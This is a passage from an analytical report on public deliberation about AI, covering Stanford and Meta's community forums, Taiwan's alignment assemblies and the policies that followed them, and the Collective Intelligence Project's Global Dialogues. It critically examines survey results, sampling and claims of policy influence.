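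The 2025 participants also wanted agents to ask users about their culture rather than infer it from location or language. For example, a system relying on location would treat a Nigerian living in Texas as a Texan. Asking also respects the privacy concerns of 2023, because the user decides what to reveal. The 2025 summaries do not record whether participants wanted the human rights exception to apply when a user describes norms that marginalize other people.

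### Unpredictable and offensive answers

In 2023, participants judged this by the purpose of the chatbot.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information chatbots should put predictable answers first | 70.9% → 75.8% | 63.2% → 75.0% | 69.9% → 74.8% | 71.2% → 75.8% |
| Amusement chatbots should put unpredictable, edgy answers first | 52.0% → 49.3% | 42.3% → 47.7% | 48.8% → 55.8% | 44.1% → 49.3% |
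| Users should control the level of predictability | 67.6% → 69.4% | 59.1% → 70.4% | 66.2% → 71.9% | 66.5% → 75.2% |
| Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66.0% → 73.3% | 60.9% → 65.5% | 68.4% → 66.0% | 62.8% → 67.1% |
| Entertaining characters may give answers some find offensive | 52.4% → 45.7% | 37.5% → 44.8% | 42.5% → 49.2% | 45.1% → 52.7% |
| Assistants may give answers some find offensive | 45.0% → 37.3% | 33.0% → 33.3% | 38.4% → 40.7% | 42.3% → 38.3% |
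| Any chatbot may give answers some find offensive, if users know | 56.0% → 49.7% | 41.1% → 41.9% | 47.9% → 50.8% | 44.5% → 50.7% |

In each of the four countries, 74.8% to 75.8% of participants wanted information chatbots to give predictable answers. The countries split on entertainment chatbots. After deliberation, support for letting an entertaining character give offense fell by nearly 7 points in Brazil and rose by nearly 8 in the United States.

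Telling users what to expect did much less to make offensive answers acceptable than it did for memory. Even with that warning, only about half of Americans, Spaniards and Brazilians would accept such answers from chatbots in general, and fewer Germans would. One possible reason is that secrecy was central to the memory question, and telling users removes it, whereas an offensive joke about a group of people offends them whether or not the user expected it.

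Participants supported letting users control how predictable a chatbot's answers are. Stanford did not ask whether users should also control how offensive the answers are, and the support for offensive answers suggests that opinion would have been more evenly split. The results therefore do not show support for combining the two most popular ideas into a design with inoffensive answers by default and a setting for people who want something edgier. The summaries from 2024 and 2025 do not mention offensive answers.

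### Humanlike manner, emotional cues and romance

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 47.5% → 48.2% | 41.9% → 39.6% | 37.7% → 53.7% | 39.4% → 43.4% |
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user does not know | 27.2% → 23.6% | 17.1% → 14.8% | 18.0% → 18.8% | 23.4% → 18.7% |
| As humanlike as possible, if the user knows | 52.7% → 63.4% | 53.3% → 57.9% | 45.9% → 61.5% | 47.1% → 51.7% |
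| Use emotional cues to give support, only if the user knows | 64.1% → 68.0% | 67.0% → 76.3% | 57.8% → 69.2% | 54.8% → 61.3% |
| Use conversational tactics to draw out deep feelings and give support, only if the user knows | 63.6% → 71.2% | 55.5% → 56.2% | 57.9% → 66.3% | 56.9% → 56.4% |
| Friendly companionship only, no romance | 72.5% → 78.2% | 77.7% → 77.8% | 69.5% → 76.6% | 67.6% → 72.8% |
| Any use the user likes, including romance, if the user knows | 37.6% → 37.7% | 25.7% → 37.2% | 30.1% → 37.2% | 37.1% → 36.6% |
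| Any use the user desires within the law, whether or not the user knows | 65.3% → 63.7% | 50.1% → 47.3% | 50.2% → 47.5% | 46.3% → 41.8% |

Spain was the only country where a majority supported humanlike design in general, after support there rose 16 points. A majority in every country supported a humanlike manner when a proposal required that users know they are talking to an AI.

German participants also supported a chatbot that responds to feelings more than one that draws them out. After deliberation, 76.3% supported the use of emotional cues, while 56.2% supported tactics that get users to express their deepest thoughts. Both proposals described the aim sympathetically, as offering "the greatest potential support," so the results don't show whether participants would support a chatbot that reads a user's mood in order to sell something or keep the conversation going.

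Romance was the clearest case in which informing users did not win majority support. Fewer than 38% in any country supported romantic use even when users knew they were dealing with a chatbot, and more than 70% in every country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. Support also depended heavily on wording. In Brazil, 63.7% supported any legal use, whether or not the user knew, but only 37.7% supported any use "including romantic relationships" with the user's knowledge. Romance is presumably a legal use, so at least 26% of Brazilians supported the general permission but not this use. The words "within legal bounds" may have reassured some of them, and others probably hadn't thought of romance until a proposal mentioned it. Developers should not treat support for a broad freedom as approval of everything it would allow.

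In 2024, participants were "in favor of human-like AI agents that can respond to emotional cues," according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. This statement combines two features that the 2023 forum rated separately, and the more popular one, responding to emotional cues, already had majority support. It therefore does not show that acceptance of humanlike AI has grown since 2023. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* also reports broad support for responding to emotional cues in the separate forum on AI glasses in November 2025.

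Opinions about companionship were less stable. During the 2023 forum, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose by 5.7 to 10.6 points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and hardly changed in Brazil. During the 2024 forum, agreement with a similar statement fell.

The findings on chatbots as romantic partners come from the 2023 forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's results page for the 2024 forum, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, lists an April 2025 Social Media Today article on the subject, but the article describes the 2023 sample of 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It is therefore not evidence about agents or about opinion in India or Nigeria.

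### Acting without approval

The 2023 forum did not ask about actions, since chatbots took few at the time. The closest proposal was that a chatbot built for a task should not answer questions outside that task. Support rose in every country and ended at 51.9% in Brazil, 59.0% in Germany, 62.4% in Spain and 67.5% in the United States. This suggests some preference for tools with a narrow purpose. But the proposal covered only answers, and an unwanted purchase is more trouble than an unwanted answer because the user has to return it.

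By 2024 the forums were asking about agents more directly. CDDRL reports that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if the agents did not make clear what they were doing. Participants liked agents to ask clarifying questions before producing a result. Deliberation also reduced agreement with the claim that more proactive agents are intrusive. These results suggest that people welcomed agents taking the initiative to ask questions, but were warier of them acting on their own where people couldn't see it.

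The 2025 Industry-Wide Forum added the distinction between low and high stakes. Participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards for privacy or user control. Stanford and Meta both cite the user's final approval as an example of such a safeguard. With it, an agent might compare insurance policies, choose one and fill in the application, then wait for the user to check it and decide whether to send it.

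This is the most useful new finding about agents, but also one of the least precise. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that participants indicated this openness "in deliberation," which may mean that it comes from the discussions rather than the survey ratings. Its announcement doesn't give the percentage of participants who changed their minds because of a safeguard. It also groups all medical tasks together, although renewing a prescription is very different from changing the dose. It is also unclear whether one approval could cover a month of routine payments.

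Final approval also protects users only from errors they can recognize. Most people can spot a flight on the wrong date, but far fewer can tell that two medicines should not be taken together, so a confirmation button would add little safety for most patients. If participants were cautious because they feared leaks of medical data, final approval would come too late, because the agent would already have the data.

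The companies had an interest in the result. Before the event, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* said the forum would build trust, and would also "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want. PayPal handles payments and DoorDash sells deliveries, so both could gain if people let agents spend money after one confirmation. But nonprofits and academics vetted the briefing materials for balance, and a forum slanted toward the sponsors would probably have produced less caution about financial tasks.

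Results from the wearables forum, which took place the same month, provide some support for the finding on finance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked Americans how willing they were to share different kinds of data for AI research in return for some benefit. After deliberation, urban participants rated sharing financial data for help with investments or taxes 4.47 on average, and sharing preferences for recommendations such as vacation plans 5.75. The gap was also about one point among suburban and rural participants, although rural participants were less willing to share either kind of data.

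Americans in that forum also rejected letting the AI decide how people may use the glasses. Support was 19.6% for public places, 18.7% for work and school, and 16.0% for private settings. Although participants generally preferred user control, some said in the discussions that they were willing to let the glasses record on their own in an emergency, and to let them interpret the surroundings for people with disabilities without repeatedly asking permission.

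### What recurs across the forums

Participants in nine countries kept choosing notice, consent and user control, even though they were asked about different products in different words. This variety makes the agreement more convincing, since it is unlikely to depend on one country's politics or one questionnaire. However, Stanford designed all of the forums, and many of its proposals offered the same feature with and without a safeguard. Few people turn down a safeguard that appears to have no drawbacks, so this format may explain some of the agreement.

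Support was weaker when the inconvenience was visible. Telling users in every reply that they are talking to a bot is the most thorough form of notice but also the most tedious, and it lost support in all four countries in 2023. Similarly, fewer than half of the Americans in the wearables forum supported glasses that would "interrupt my experience" to ask permission. Final approval also takes effort from the user, so people may support it for a mortgage payment but find it maddening for groceries. The risk-based distinction from 2025 is consistent with this, but the published findings don't show where participants would draw the line.

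### Why the forums do not form a time series

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the wearables forum gives figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 on the share of participants who thought AI had positive impacts on their lives. After deliberation, the simple average of the national figures was 67.9% in 2023 and 81.5% in 2024. The only 2025 figure, 47.2%, is from the United States and is not directly comparable with those averages, so charting all three together would give a misleading picture of enthusiasm rising and then collapsing.

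No country took part in both 2023 and 2024. The 2023 countries included Germany (61.0%) and the United States (54.4%), while the 2024 countries included Nigeria (88.7%) and Turkey (87.8%). Because Meta chose different countries, the average could have risen even if opinion in every country had stayed the same. The 2025 figure is low largely because it covers only the United States, which already had the lowest share in 2023.

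Results can be fairly compared over time only within the United States (2023 and 2025) and within India (2024 and 2025), and only on questions with matching wording. The US question about positive impacts seems to qualify. Before deliberation, the figure was 49.8% in 2023 and 38.2% in 2025, a fall of 11.6 points. Deliberation raised it by 4.6 points in 2023 and by 9.0 in 2025, which narrowed the gap to 7.2 points. (Stanford's text gives the final gap as 9.7 points, which does not match its own table.) With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points, so the decline is clearer before deliberation than after it. Stanford attributes the 2025 figure to the wearables forum in one place and to the Industry-Wide Forum in another.

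The question about positive impacts also concerns AI in general. On how AI should behave, the American results are most comparable on disclosure, but in 2023 participants chose how often a chatbot should identify itself, while the 2025 summary records only that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The Indian results are most comparable on cultural tailoring, which participants preferred to standardized agents in both 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with stable opinion, but the 2024 summaries combine India with four other countries, so they cannot show whether Indian support rose or fell.

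## Taiwan's alignment assemblies and the policies that followed

The companies that sponsored the Meta and industry forums could act on the answers by changing their own products. When Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked the public about AI, most of the recommendations were for others to carry out, such as foreign platforms, a testing center or the legislature. This slows follow-through and makes it easy to credit a forum with a law that merely came after it.

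Checking dates and wording catches many of these mistakes. A forum cannot have originated a measure that the government had adopted or planned before the forum met, and participants cannot have recommended something they neither rated nor proposed. If a measure passes both checks, the best evidence is a document in which the body that adopted it credits the forum and shows what that body changed as a result.

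### The 2023 workshops

The Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project's program in May 2023. In a conversation with OpenAI that the ministry later published, Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, described plans for an online stage in June and a face-to-face stage in July. Both started later than planned. The online survey ran until 1 August, and the workshops took place in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September.

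The online stage used Polis, open-source software on which people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, so organizers can look for statements that every group supports. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, 403 people cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, or about 21 votes each. Of those who voted on each statement, 95% agreed that AI-generated content should label the sources it refers to, and 92% agreed that public servants need training before they use AI in their work. Only 36% agreed that the government's use of AI to carry out its duties is trustworthy, but 5% disagreed, so most must have passed. That result is less reliable than the one on labeling sources, because 48 people voted on it, compared with 145.

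The two workshops drew 95 people. Most were volunteers who had contributed to the ministry's Ideathon, a competition for ideas, and the rest were experts the ministry invited. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, and about 87% were under 50.

A team from National Chengchi University ran the sessions. Each opened with a short play in which an office worker uses AI to finish a photo contest entry in under six hours, and a judge objects that parts of it come from other people's work. Participants then sat at six tables, each with its own topic, such as intellectual property or the government's internal use of AI. They discussed benefits and risks in the first round and policy tools in the second.

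In one session, most groups thought data had to be traceable, and they accepted AI as a coach or judge if humans kept part of the decision. They also asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labor that AI frees up. The other session was more interventionist, with participants calling for compulsory marks on work made with AI and raising the possibility of deeper government oversight of data. Most groups in the first session saw no need for the next Ideathon to separate AI entries from the rest if entrants declared how much AI they had used, while participants in the second wanted separate categories.

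The ministry describes these participants as representing the people, and calls their views "the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance." In the same report, it acknowledges that they were volunteers and invitees, that some knew little about their assigned topic, and that nobody could guarantee an effect on policy. The second description is more accurate. The workshops are useful for collecting ideas and objections, but not for measuring how many people in Taiwan share them.

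In *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs promised to use the discussions to adjust a language model. The following April, Tang told AI companies that the survey and workshops had produced "constitutional documents" for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese model built on Meta's open models. This is the clearest claim that the deliberations were acted on. The ministry's workshop report does not include such a document, so it does not show which conclusions were used to train the model.

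### Who took part in the March 2024 poll

The participants in the ministry's next event, on 23 March 2024, were much closer to a sample of the public. The event was a deliberative poll, though the ministry calls it a citizens' deliberative assembly. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University organized it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The subject was "information integrity" (whether people can rely on what they find online), particularly how large platforms should use AI to protect it.

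The organizers sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers through 111, the government's official text service, and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. From the people who replied, they selected participants to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 447 people attended and 436 of them completed both surveys. The participants met in 44 small groups, 12 of them made up of people working in digital industries.

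The sample was much less typical in other ways. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 88.3% of participants had at least a college education. The organizers had wanted 53.6% to be people who need a computer or the internet for work, in line with a national survey, but the actual figure was 92.7%. The ministry weighted the answers only by gender, age and region, so weighting did not directly correct either imbalance. People who answer a text message from the government may also trust it more than people who ignore one. (The report gives 233 men and 213 women, which makes 446. With 223 men, the total comes out right and the percentages are within 0.1 points.)

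Seven experts advised on the briefing materials. Participants also watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each, and each group chose two questions for a panel of experts. There were two sessions covering four topics:

1. Should platforms regulate themselves more, or should the government supervise them more?
2. How should platforms use AI to help users analyze new threats to information integrity?
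3. How should platforms use AI to help users maintain information integrity?
4. How should platforms use AI to raise the standards of information integrity?

### What participants supported

The ministry published the final level of support for each proposal and, in most cases, the change in support. The "before" figures in this table are the final level minus the change.

| Topic | Proposal | Before | After |
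|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| 1 | The government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 1 | The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| 1 | The government should suspend AI systems that violate standards until they pass review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
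| 2 | Platforms should adopt new technology to detect AI-generated content | About 86% | 89% |
| 2 | Platforms should require users to label or watermark AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| 2 | Platforms should detect AI-generated posts automatically and label them | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| 2 | Platforms should notify users who have seen misinformation and correct it | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| 2 | Platforms should find users who often see misinformation and offer them training | Not given | 75.0% |
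| 3 | The AI Evaluation Center should test language models for information integrity | Not given | 87.9% |
| 3 | Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Platforms' generative AI should rely mainly on internationally accredited information | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 | Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate standards until they pass review | 91.8% | 86.9% |
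| 4 | Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| 4 | Platforms should show users short lessons on spotting AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| 4 | Platforms should make it easy to report content and to appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% |
| 4 | An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |

The first topic was worded as a choice between platform and government responsibility, but participants rated the two separately. At least 71.5% must have agreed that both should bear "primary" responsibility. In its summary, the ministry highlights only the 85% for platforms and presents it as support for stronger self-regulation, as does Liu. A reader of the summary alone would conclude that participants preferred self-regulation to government supervision, but support for the two was practically equal.

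Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals. The ministry takes this as a sign that deliberation made people more cautious, and it may be right, but it compared participants only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group. Support for most proposals also started at around 90%, where there is more room to fall than to rise, so some of the smaller declines could be regression to the mean.

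The 27.5-point fall in support for disclosing algorithms is almost three times the next largest, too large to dismiss in that way. The ministry does not explain it, but participants may have heard that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people evade detection. An ordinary poll would have been most misleading on this question, because it would have found more than four in five people in favor.

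Agreement that AI has a positive impact on daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5%, while agreement that it has a negative impact rose by 18.8 points to 34.9%. Participants apparently left with more reasons both to like AI and to worry about it.

### How recommendations to a government differ

Only two of the 17 proposals, on diverse sources and internationally accredited information, concern what a model should say. A developer can reuse these two fairly directly. They are also consistent with the support for globally recognized authorities in Meta's October 2023 forum. Of the rest, ten concern how platforms run their services, three concern the government, one is for the evaluation center and one would give a job to a citizens' group.

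These other proposals leave more to settle. To fine a platform, a government needs the legal power to do so and a way to collect from companies based abroad. To suspend an AI system, somebody must first decide that it has violated a standard. Participants asked the experts, among other things, whether fines would be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules, how the government could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether it could judge the truth of content without suppressing free speech. The 83.5% support for suspending AI systems therefore shows approval of the power in principle, but doesn't establish who should hold it.

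The discussions also produced conclusions with no reported percentage of support. The first of three outcomes in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* is that the government should invite the public to help shape AI rules. None of the 17 proposals covered this, though the groups raised it in their questions. The ministry also reports that participants leaned toward giving every user a unique anonymous digital ID, but it gives no rating for the idea.

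### The meeting with AI companies

The ministry had promised to follow the poll with a meeting of stakeholders, and on 17 April 2024 it met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The poll clearly influenced the agenda. In the transcript, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang asks the companies to respond to three demands from participants:

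- generative AI should be clearly marked and should cite its sources
- platforms should temporarily suspend users who persistently post deceptive content
- AI tools should add watermarks or signatures to what they generate

These match proposals that 86.9% to 90.1% of participants supported, although the third shifts the job of labeling from users to the makers of AI tools.

In response, the companies mostly described existing measures. Google's representative pointed to a YouTube labeling tool that had launched in March. The poll cannot have prompted it, because it had been announced the previous December. OpenAI had begun attaching metadata to DALL·E images to show their origin, but its representative, Teddy Lee, noted that people could remove it by taking a screenshot. Meta's Max Chen said that the company still had no tool for users to disclose AI content in ordinary posts, and he objected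 to treating AI-generated content as harmful in itself. Microsoft replied in writing after the meeting, citing its 2018 principles and its commitments to the White House.

The ministry also asked for access to new models before their release in Taiwan so that its AI Evaluation Center could test them. OpenAI was open to this and suggested a program like its existing one for researchers. Chen pointed out that anyone could download and test Meta's open models, and offered to take the center's standards to the product teams. Google's representative preferred to supply documentation and warned that submitting models could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets. Tang explained that the center wanted only to send prompts to the model, not to hold a copy of it, and the representative agreed to take the request back to her team. Microsoft declined to comment because it licenses its language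 model from OpenAI.

In its announcement of the meeting, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reports "preliminary agreement" from Meta and OpenAI, which is fair. Its longer report on the poll describes the companies as a group as positive about submitting their models, which overstates what Google and Microsoft said. Neither document reports that a company gave the center early access to a model. The companies also had a reason to sound cooperative. Tang told them she was not speaking as a regulator, but that same week her ministry had become the authority responsible for large online advertising platforms.

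### The AI Evaluation Center

The center opened on 6 December 2023, more than three months before the poll. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the government's AI action plan for 2023 to 2026 already included setting it up. So the poll did not lead to its creation, but could still have changed what the center tests.

Tang told the companies that the center can test some qualities automatically. For example, it can ask a model to translate a sentence about potatoes into Taiwanese Mandarin and check that the model uses the Taiwanese word for potato, not the one common in mainland China. Other qualities, such as integrity, need a definition that society accepts, and Tang said the ministry was holding its assemblies to find one.

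The proposal that the center should test for information integrity is the easiest of the 17 to follow up, because it is specific, it had 87.9% support, and the ministry set up the center. Comparing the center's criteria before and after March 2024 would show whether it added such a test. The ministry's accounts of the poll and the company meeting do not record that it did.

### The law against fraudulent advertising

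The strongest case that deliberation influenced legislation is the Fraudulent Crime Harm Prevention Act, which the cabinet proposed in draft in 2024. The draft barred online advertising platforms from carrying fraudulent advertisements and required a disclosure on any advertisement with a deepfake or other AI-generated image of a person. The disclosure rule resembles the two labeling proposals, which about nine in ten participants supported. Tang told the companies in April that the coming act would "incorporate some of these measures."

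The evidence that the poll influenced the bill goes beyond timing, since the minister responsible linked the two before the bill was adopted. But the ministry wrote only that the results "correspond to" the draft, and its report does not identify a provision that the drafters added or changed because of the poll. The bill was already moving forward less than four weeks after participants met, so work on it had probably begun earlier. A government facing a wave of deepfake fraud might well have required disclosure even without the poll.

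Tang later claimed much more in testimony to Canada's Senate on 27 April 2026 (*A Good Enough Ancestor*, Tang 2026). She described the same 447-person event as a response to AI-generated scam advertisements. She said the government implemented ideas that more than 85% of participants supported, including joint liability, know-your-customer rules (which require a business to verify its customers' identities) and slowing connections to foreign platforms that do not comply.

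None of these three measures is among the 17 proposals in the ministry's report. The proposal for heavy fines is the closest to joint liability, and none of the proposals would require platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. Participants asked how to enforce penalties against foreign companies. Slowing those companies' connections is one possible answer, but the report does not record anyone suggesting it. The poll also did not focus on advertisements. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the poll's subject as false information, deepfakes, forged media and similar problems. Participants may have discussed the three measures in their small groups, but the published results do not show 85% support for any of them.

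Tang also testified that advertisements with deepfakes or impersonations were down by more than 90% throughout 2025. The published testimony gives no source for this figure. Even if it is correct, the figure is evidence about how well the rules worked and does little to show where they came from.

### The AI Basic Act and the risk framework

The cabinet was already drafting the AI Basic Act when the ministry joined the alignment assemblies in 2023, so the Act did not originate with them. The government published a draft on 15 July 2024, and the cabinet approved a version on 28 August 2025, according to an official's report on a trip to an AI conference (王, 2025, *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*). The Taipei Times reported that the legislature passed the Act on 23 December 2025 and that it was promulgated in January 2026.

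The ministry had hoped the assemblies would inform policymakers, and some of their content overlaps with the cabinet's draft of the Act. The draft listed human autonomy among its principles, and 92% of those who voted on the question in the 2023 survey agreed that the final judgment on AI matters belongs to humans. But human control is a standard principle in international AI guidelines, and the drafters could easily have taken it from there. In its reports on the workshops and the poll, the ministry does not claim credit for any provision of the Act. The assemblies came before the Act, but this evidence does not show that they shaped it.

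The Act mostly sets principles and leaves detailed rules to others. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) reports that government agencies had to assess the risks of their own AI use by July 2026 and ministries have until January 2028 to write rules for the industries they oversee. Public recommendations could still influence those rules.

To guide these ministries, the Act calls for a common way to classify AI risks. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent a draft framework to the cabinet in March 2026 and released version 1.0 on 7 July. The lawyers Tseng and Cheng describe it in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* as a common standard for the authorities that regulate each sector. Each authority lists how its sector uses AI, identifies the risks, assesses how serious they are and decides how to respond.

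The executive summary of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), refers people with concerns about AI to a section on how stakeholders can participate. The summary does not mention the 2023 workshops or the 2024 poll. A right for stakeholders to comment would be consistent with what participants asked for, but hearings and written consultations could satisfy that right without a random sample or any deliberation.

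### Whether there are assemblies for every category of AI risk

Tang, who is no longer minister, has described a much larger program than these events suggest. She says the ministry held assemblies on information integrity and on the public sector's use of AI while she was there, and "now they do this for every category of AI risk." For each category, she says, the ministry brings in the people the AI systems harm, and together they set the terms on which those systems may enter Taiwan.

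The first part is mostly right. The information integrity assembly is the March 2024 poll. The public sector assembly may be the 2023 workshops, where the government's own use of AI was one of six topics. Tang's totals vary with what she includes. In another conversation, she counted four assemblies, some in collaboration with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The ministry's own pages do not support the claim about every category. The clearest test is three 2026 studies of how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality, all areas of risk for which the ministry could have gathered the people affected. The legislature requested the studies when it passed the Act and allowed three months for them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' study on children, *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告*, explains that several ministries carried out all three assessments together and consulted a list of named individuals. Its study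 on human rights, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, describes the ministry's general approach as dialogue with regulators, industry, experts and civil society. This kind of consultation is much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people by lot.

Other recent events on the Ministry of Digital Affairs' pages include an expert symposium on Taiwan's own AI models and a visit by a Japanese scholar of AI governance in January 2026. Tang may be using "assembly" for any meeting with affected groups, and some of those meetings may have left no public report. But she told the companies in April 2024 that the ministry aimed to hold assemblies at least twice a year. That rate would have meant about five more by October 2026, and the ministry's pages list no later event with recruitment figures and results like those it published for March 2024.

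## Global Dialogues: repeating the questions every two months

Deliberative polls are hard to repeat because recruiting hundreds of people for a day or a weekend takes time and money. The Collective Intelligence Project, Taiwan's partner in the 2023 assemblies, chose a much shorter format for its Global Dialogues so that it could hold one every two months. In each round, about 1,000 people from some 70 countries spend around half an hour online answering questions about AI.

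### How a round works

Each round adds questions on a particular topic to the recurring ones, and the Collective Intelligence Project lets companies, governments and other partners submit their own. Translators and software put the questions into seven languages. Prolific, the recruitment service, then fills quotas for each region in proportion to the region's share of the world's population. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study for Prolific, gives the example of Southeast Asia, which would get 8.5% of the places if it had 8.5% of the population. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many participants, but elsewhere it offers places to anyone in the region, first come, first served.

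Participants answer and vote on the Remesh platform. Nobody could read 1,000 answers in half an hour, so Remesh uses votes and a predictive algorithm to rank the answers by how widely people agree with them. An agreement figure may therefore include predicted votes as well as actual ones, which is worth checking before quoting it.

A sample of 1,000 spread over 70 countries has about 14 people per country, so a round says very little about any one of them. Regional results are shaky too. The 85 people from Southeast Asia in Banks's example would have a margin of error of at least 10.6 percentage points. The project still draws strong conclusions from regional differences. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, its staff report that agreement on a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88%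 in Central America, and conclude that top-down, universal governance of AI will fail. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so a proportional sample would include about ten people from there. (One person in eight and seven in eight also round to 13% and 88%.)

### The rounds so far

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarizes the 2025 Global Dialogues index, which covers seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. The organization's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, reports six dialogues and over 10,000 participants. Six rounds of the usual size would have about 6,000 participants, so the larger number may include other events.

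The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* gives dates and sizes for four rounds. The third had 986 participants in March 2025, the fourth and fifth had 1,058 and 1,065 in May, and the sixth had 1,032 in August. Two rounds in one month do not fit the two-month schedule, so one of the dates may be wrong. The fourth round was about relationships between people and AI, and the sixth about agents. Other topics have included AI personality and end-of-life care.

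For 2026, the project planned to expand in the Global South, publish a yearly index and add panels that follow the same people over time. The review does not give dates or topics for the 2026 rounds. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (August 2026) relays some figures that are missing from the project's summary of the index, but does not identify the round they come from.

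### Trust in chatbots and in politicians

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said the same of elected officials. The most widely repeated version of this finding is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but participants probably weren't asked to compare the two. The figures imply only that at least 30% trusted their chatbot but not their officials. The 58% would include anyone who trusts both but has more faith in their representative, and leave out anyone who distrusts both but distrusts chatbots less.

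The project also reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust the companies that make them. It asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether companies do what is right, so the different wording may explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36.9% of participants distrusted AI companies and 15.5% distrusted chatbots.

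According to the index, 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. The project's snapshot presents this as the global public "consistently" saying that AI could do better, although most participants did not agree. Even those who agreed may not want AI in charge. CleanTechnica, relaying Bloomberg, reports that almost half of respondents would like AI's help with decisions about local services, but only 3.7% would let it make the choice.

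### Emotional support, romance and consciousness

In the index, 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, 43% weekly and 15% daily. Only 17% find AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would consider having one. This is consistent with the opposition to romantic chatbots in Meta's 2023 forum.

Opinions about companionship also depend on the user's age. About 81% of participants saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, but 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73% wanted adults to discourage attachment. When asked about a lonely older person, only 12.6% thought the risks generally outweighed the benefits. A developer could reasonably conclude that an AI companion should behave differently with children than with older people.

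The 67% figure warrants more caution. Весь Харьков's *Довіри мало. Лише 16% американців вважають, що ШІ принесе користь суспільству*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and only half used chatbots at all. The two surveys covered different populations and used different questions, but the gap is very large. One likely reason is that everyone in the Global Dialogues has signed up for paid online studies. Pew's international survey, described in *How People Around the World View AI*, uses national samples and a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews, which can reach people who spend little time online.

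The project's claim that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious rests on a question that combined two things. It asked whether people had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious," and 36.3% said yes. Someone who only felt understood could honestly say yes. Asked what had given them this impression, one participant wrote that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected," and 45 others agreed. Another wrote "By selecting what tasks I need," which 38 supported. These answers sound like descriptions of a useful product, which a reader couldn't tell from the percentage alone.

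### The round on agents

The project prepared its sixth round with the organizers of the Industry-Wide Forum, which drew on the findings that November. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants preferred systems that ask before acting, even if this makes them slower, in high-stakes settings such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organizing family logistics. Three quarters considered automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI very important. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error.

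These figures are useful because the forum's public summary describes a similar preference only in words. The question about permission also mentioned a drawback, slower performance, which makes the support more convincing than support for a safeguard with no apparent drawback. But participants only had to imagine this small drawback for half an hour, and they had hardly any experience to draw on, since almost none had let an AI handle their finances. The agreement with the forum is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two organizers worked on the questions together.

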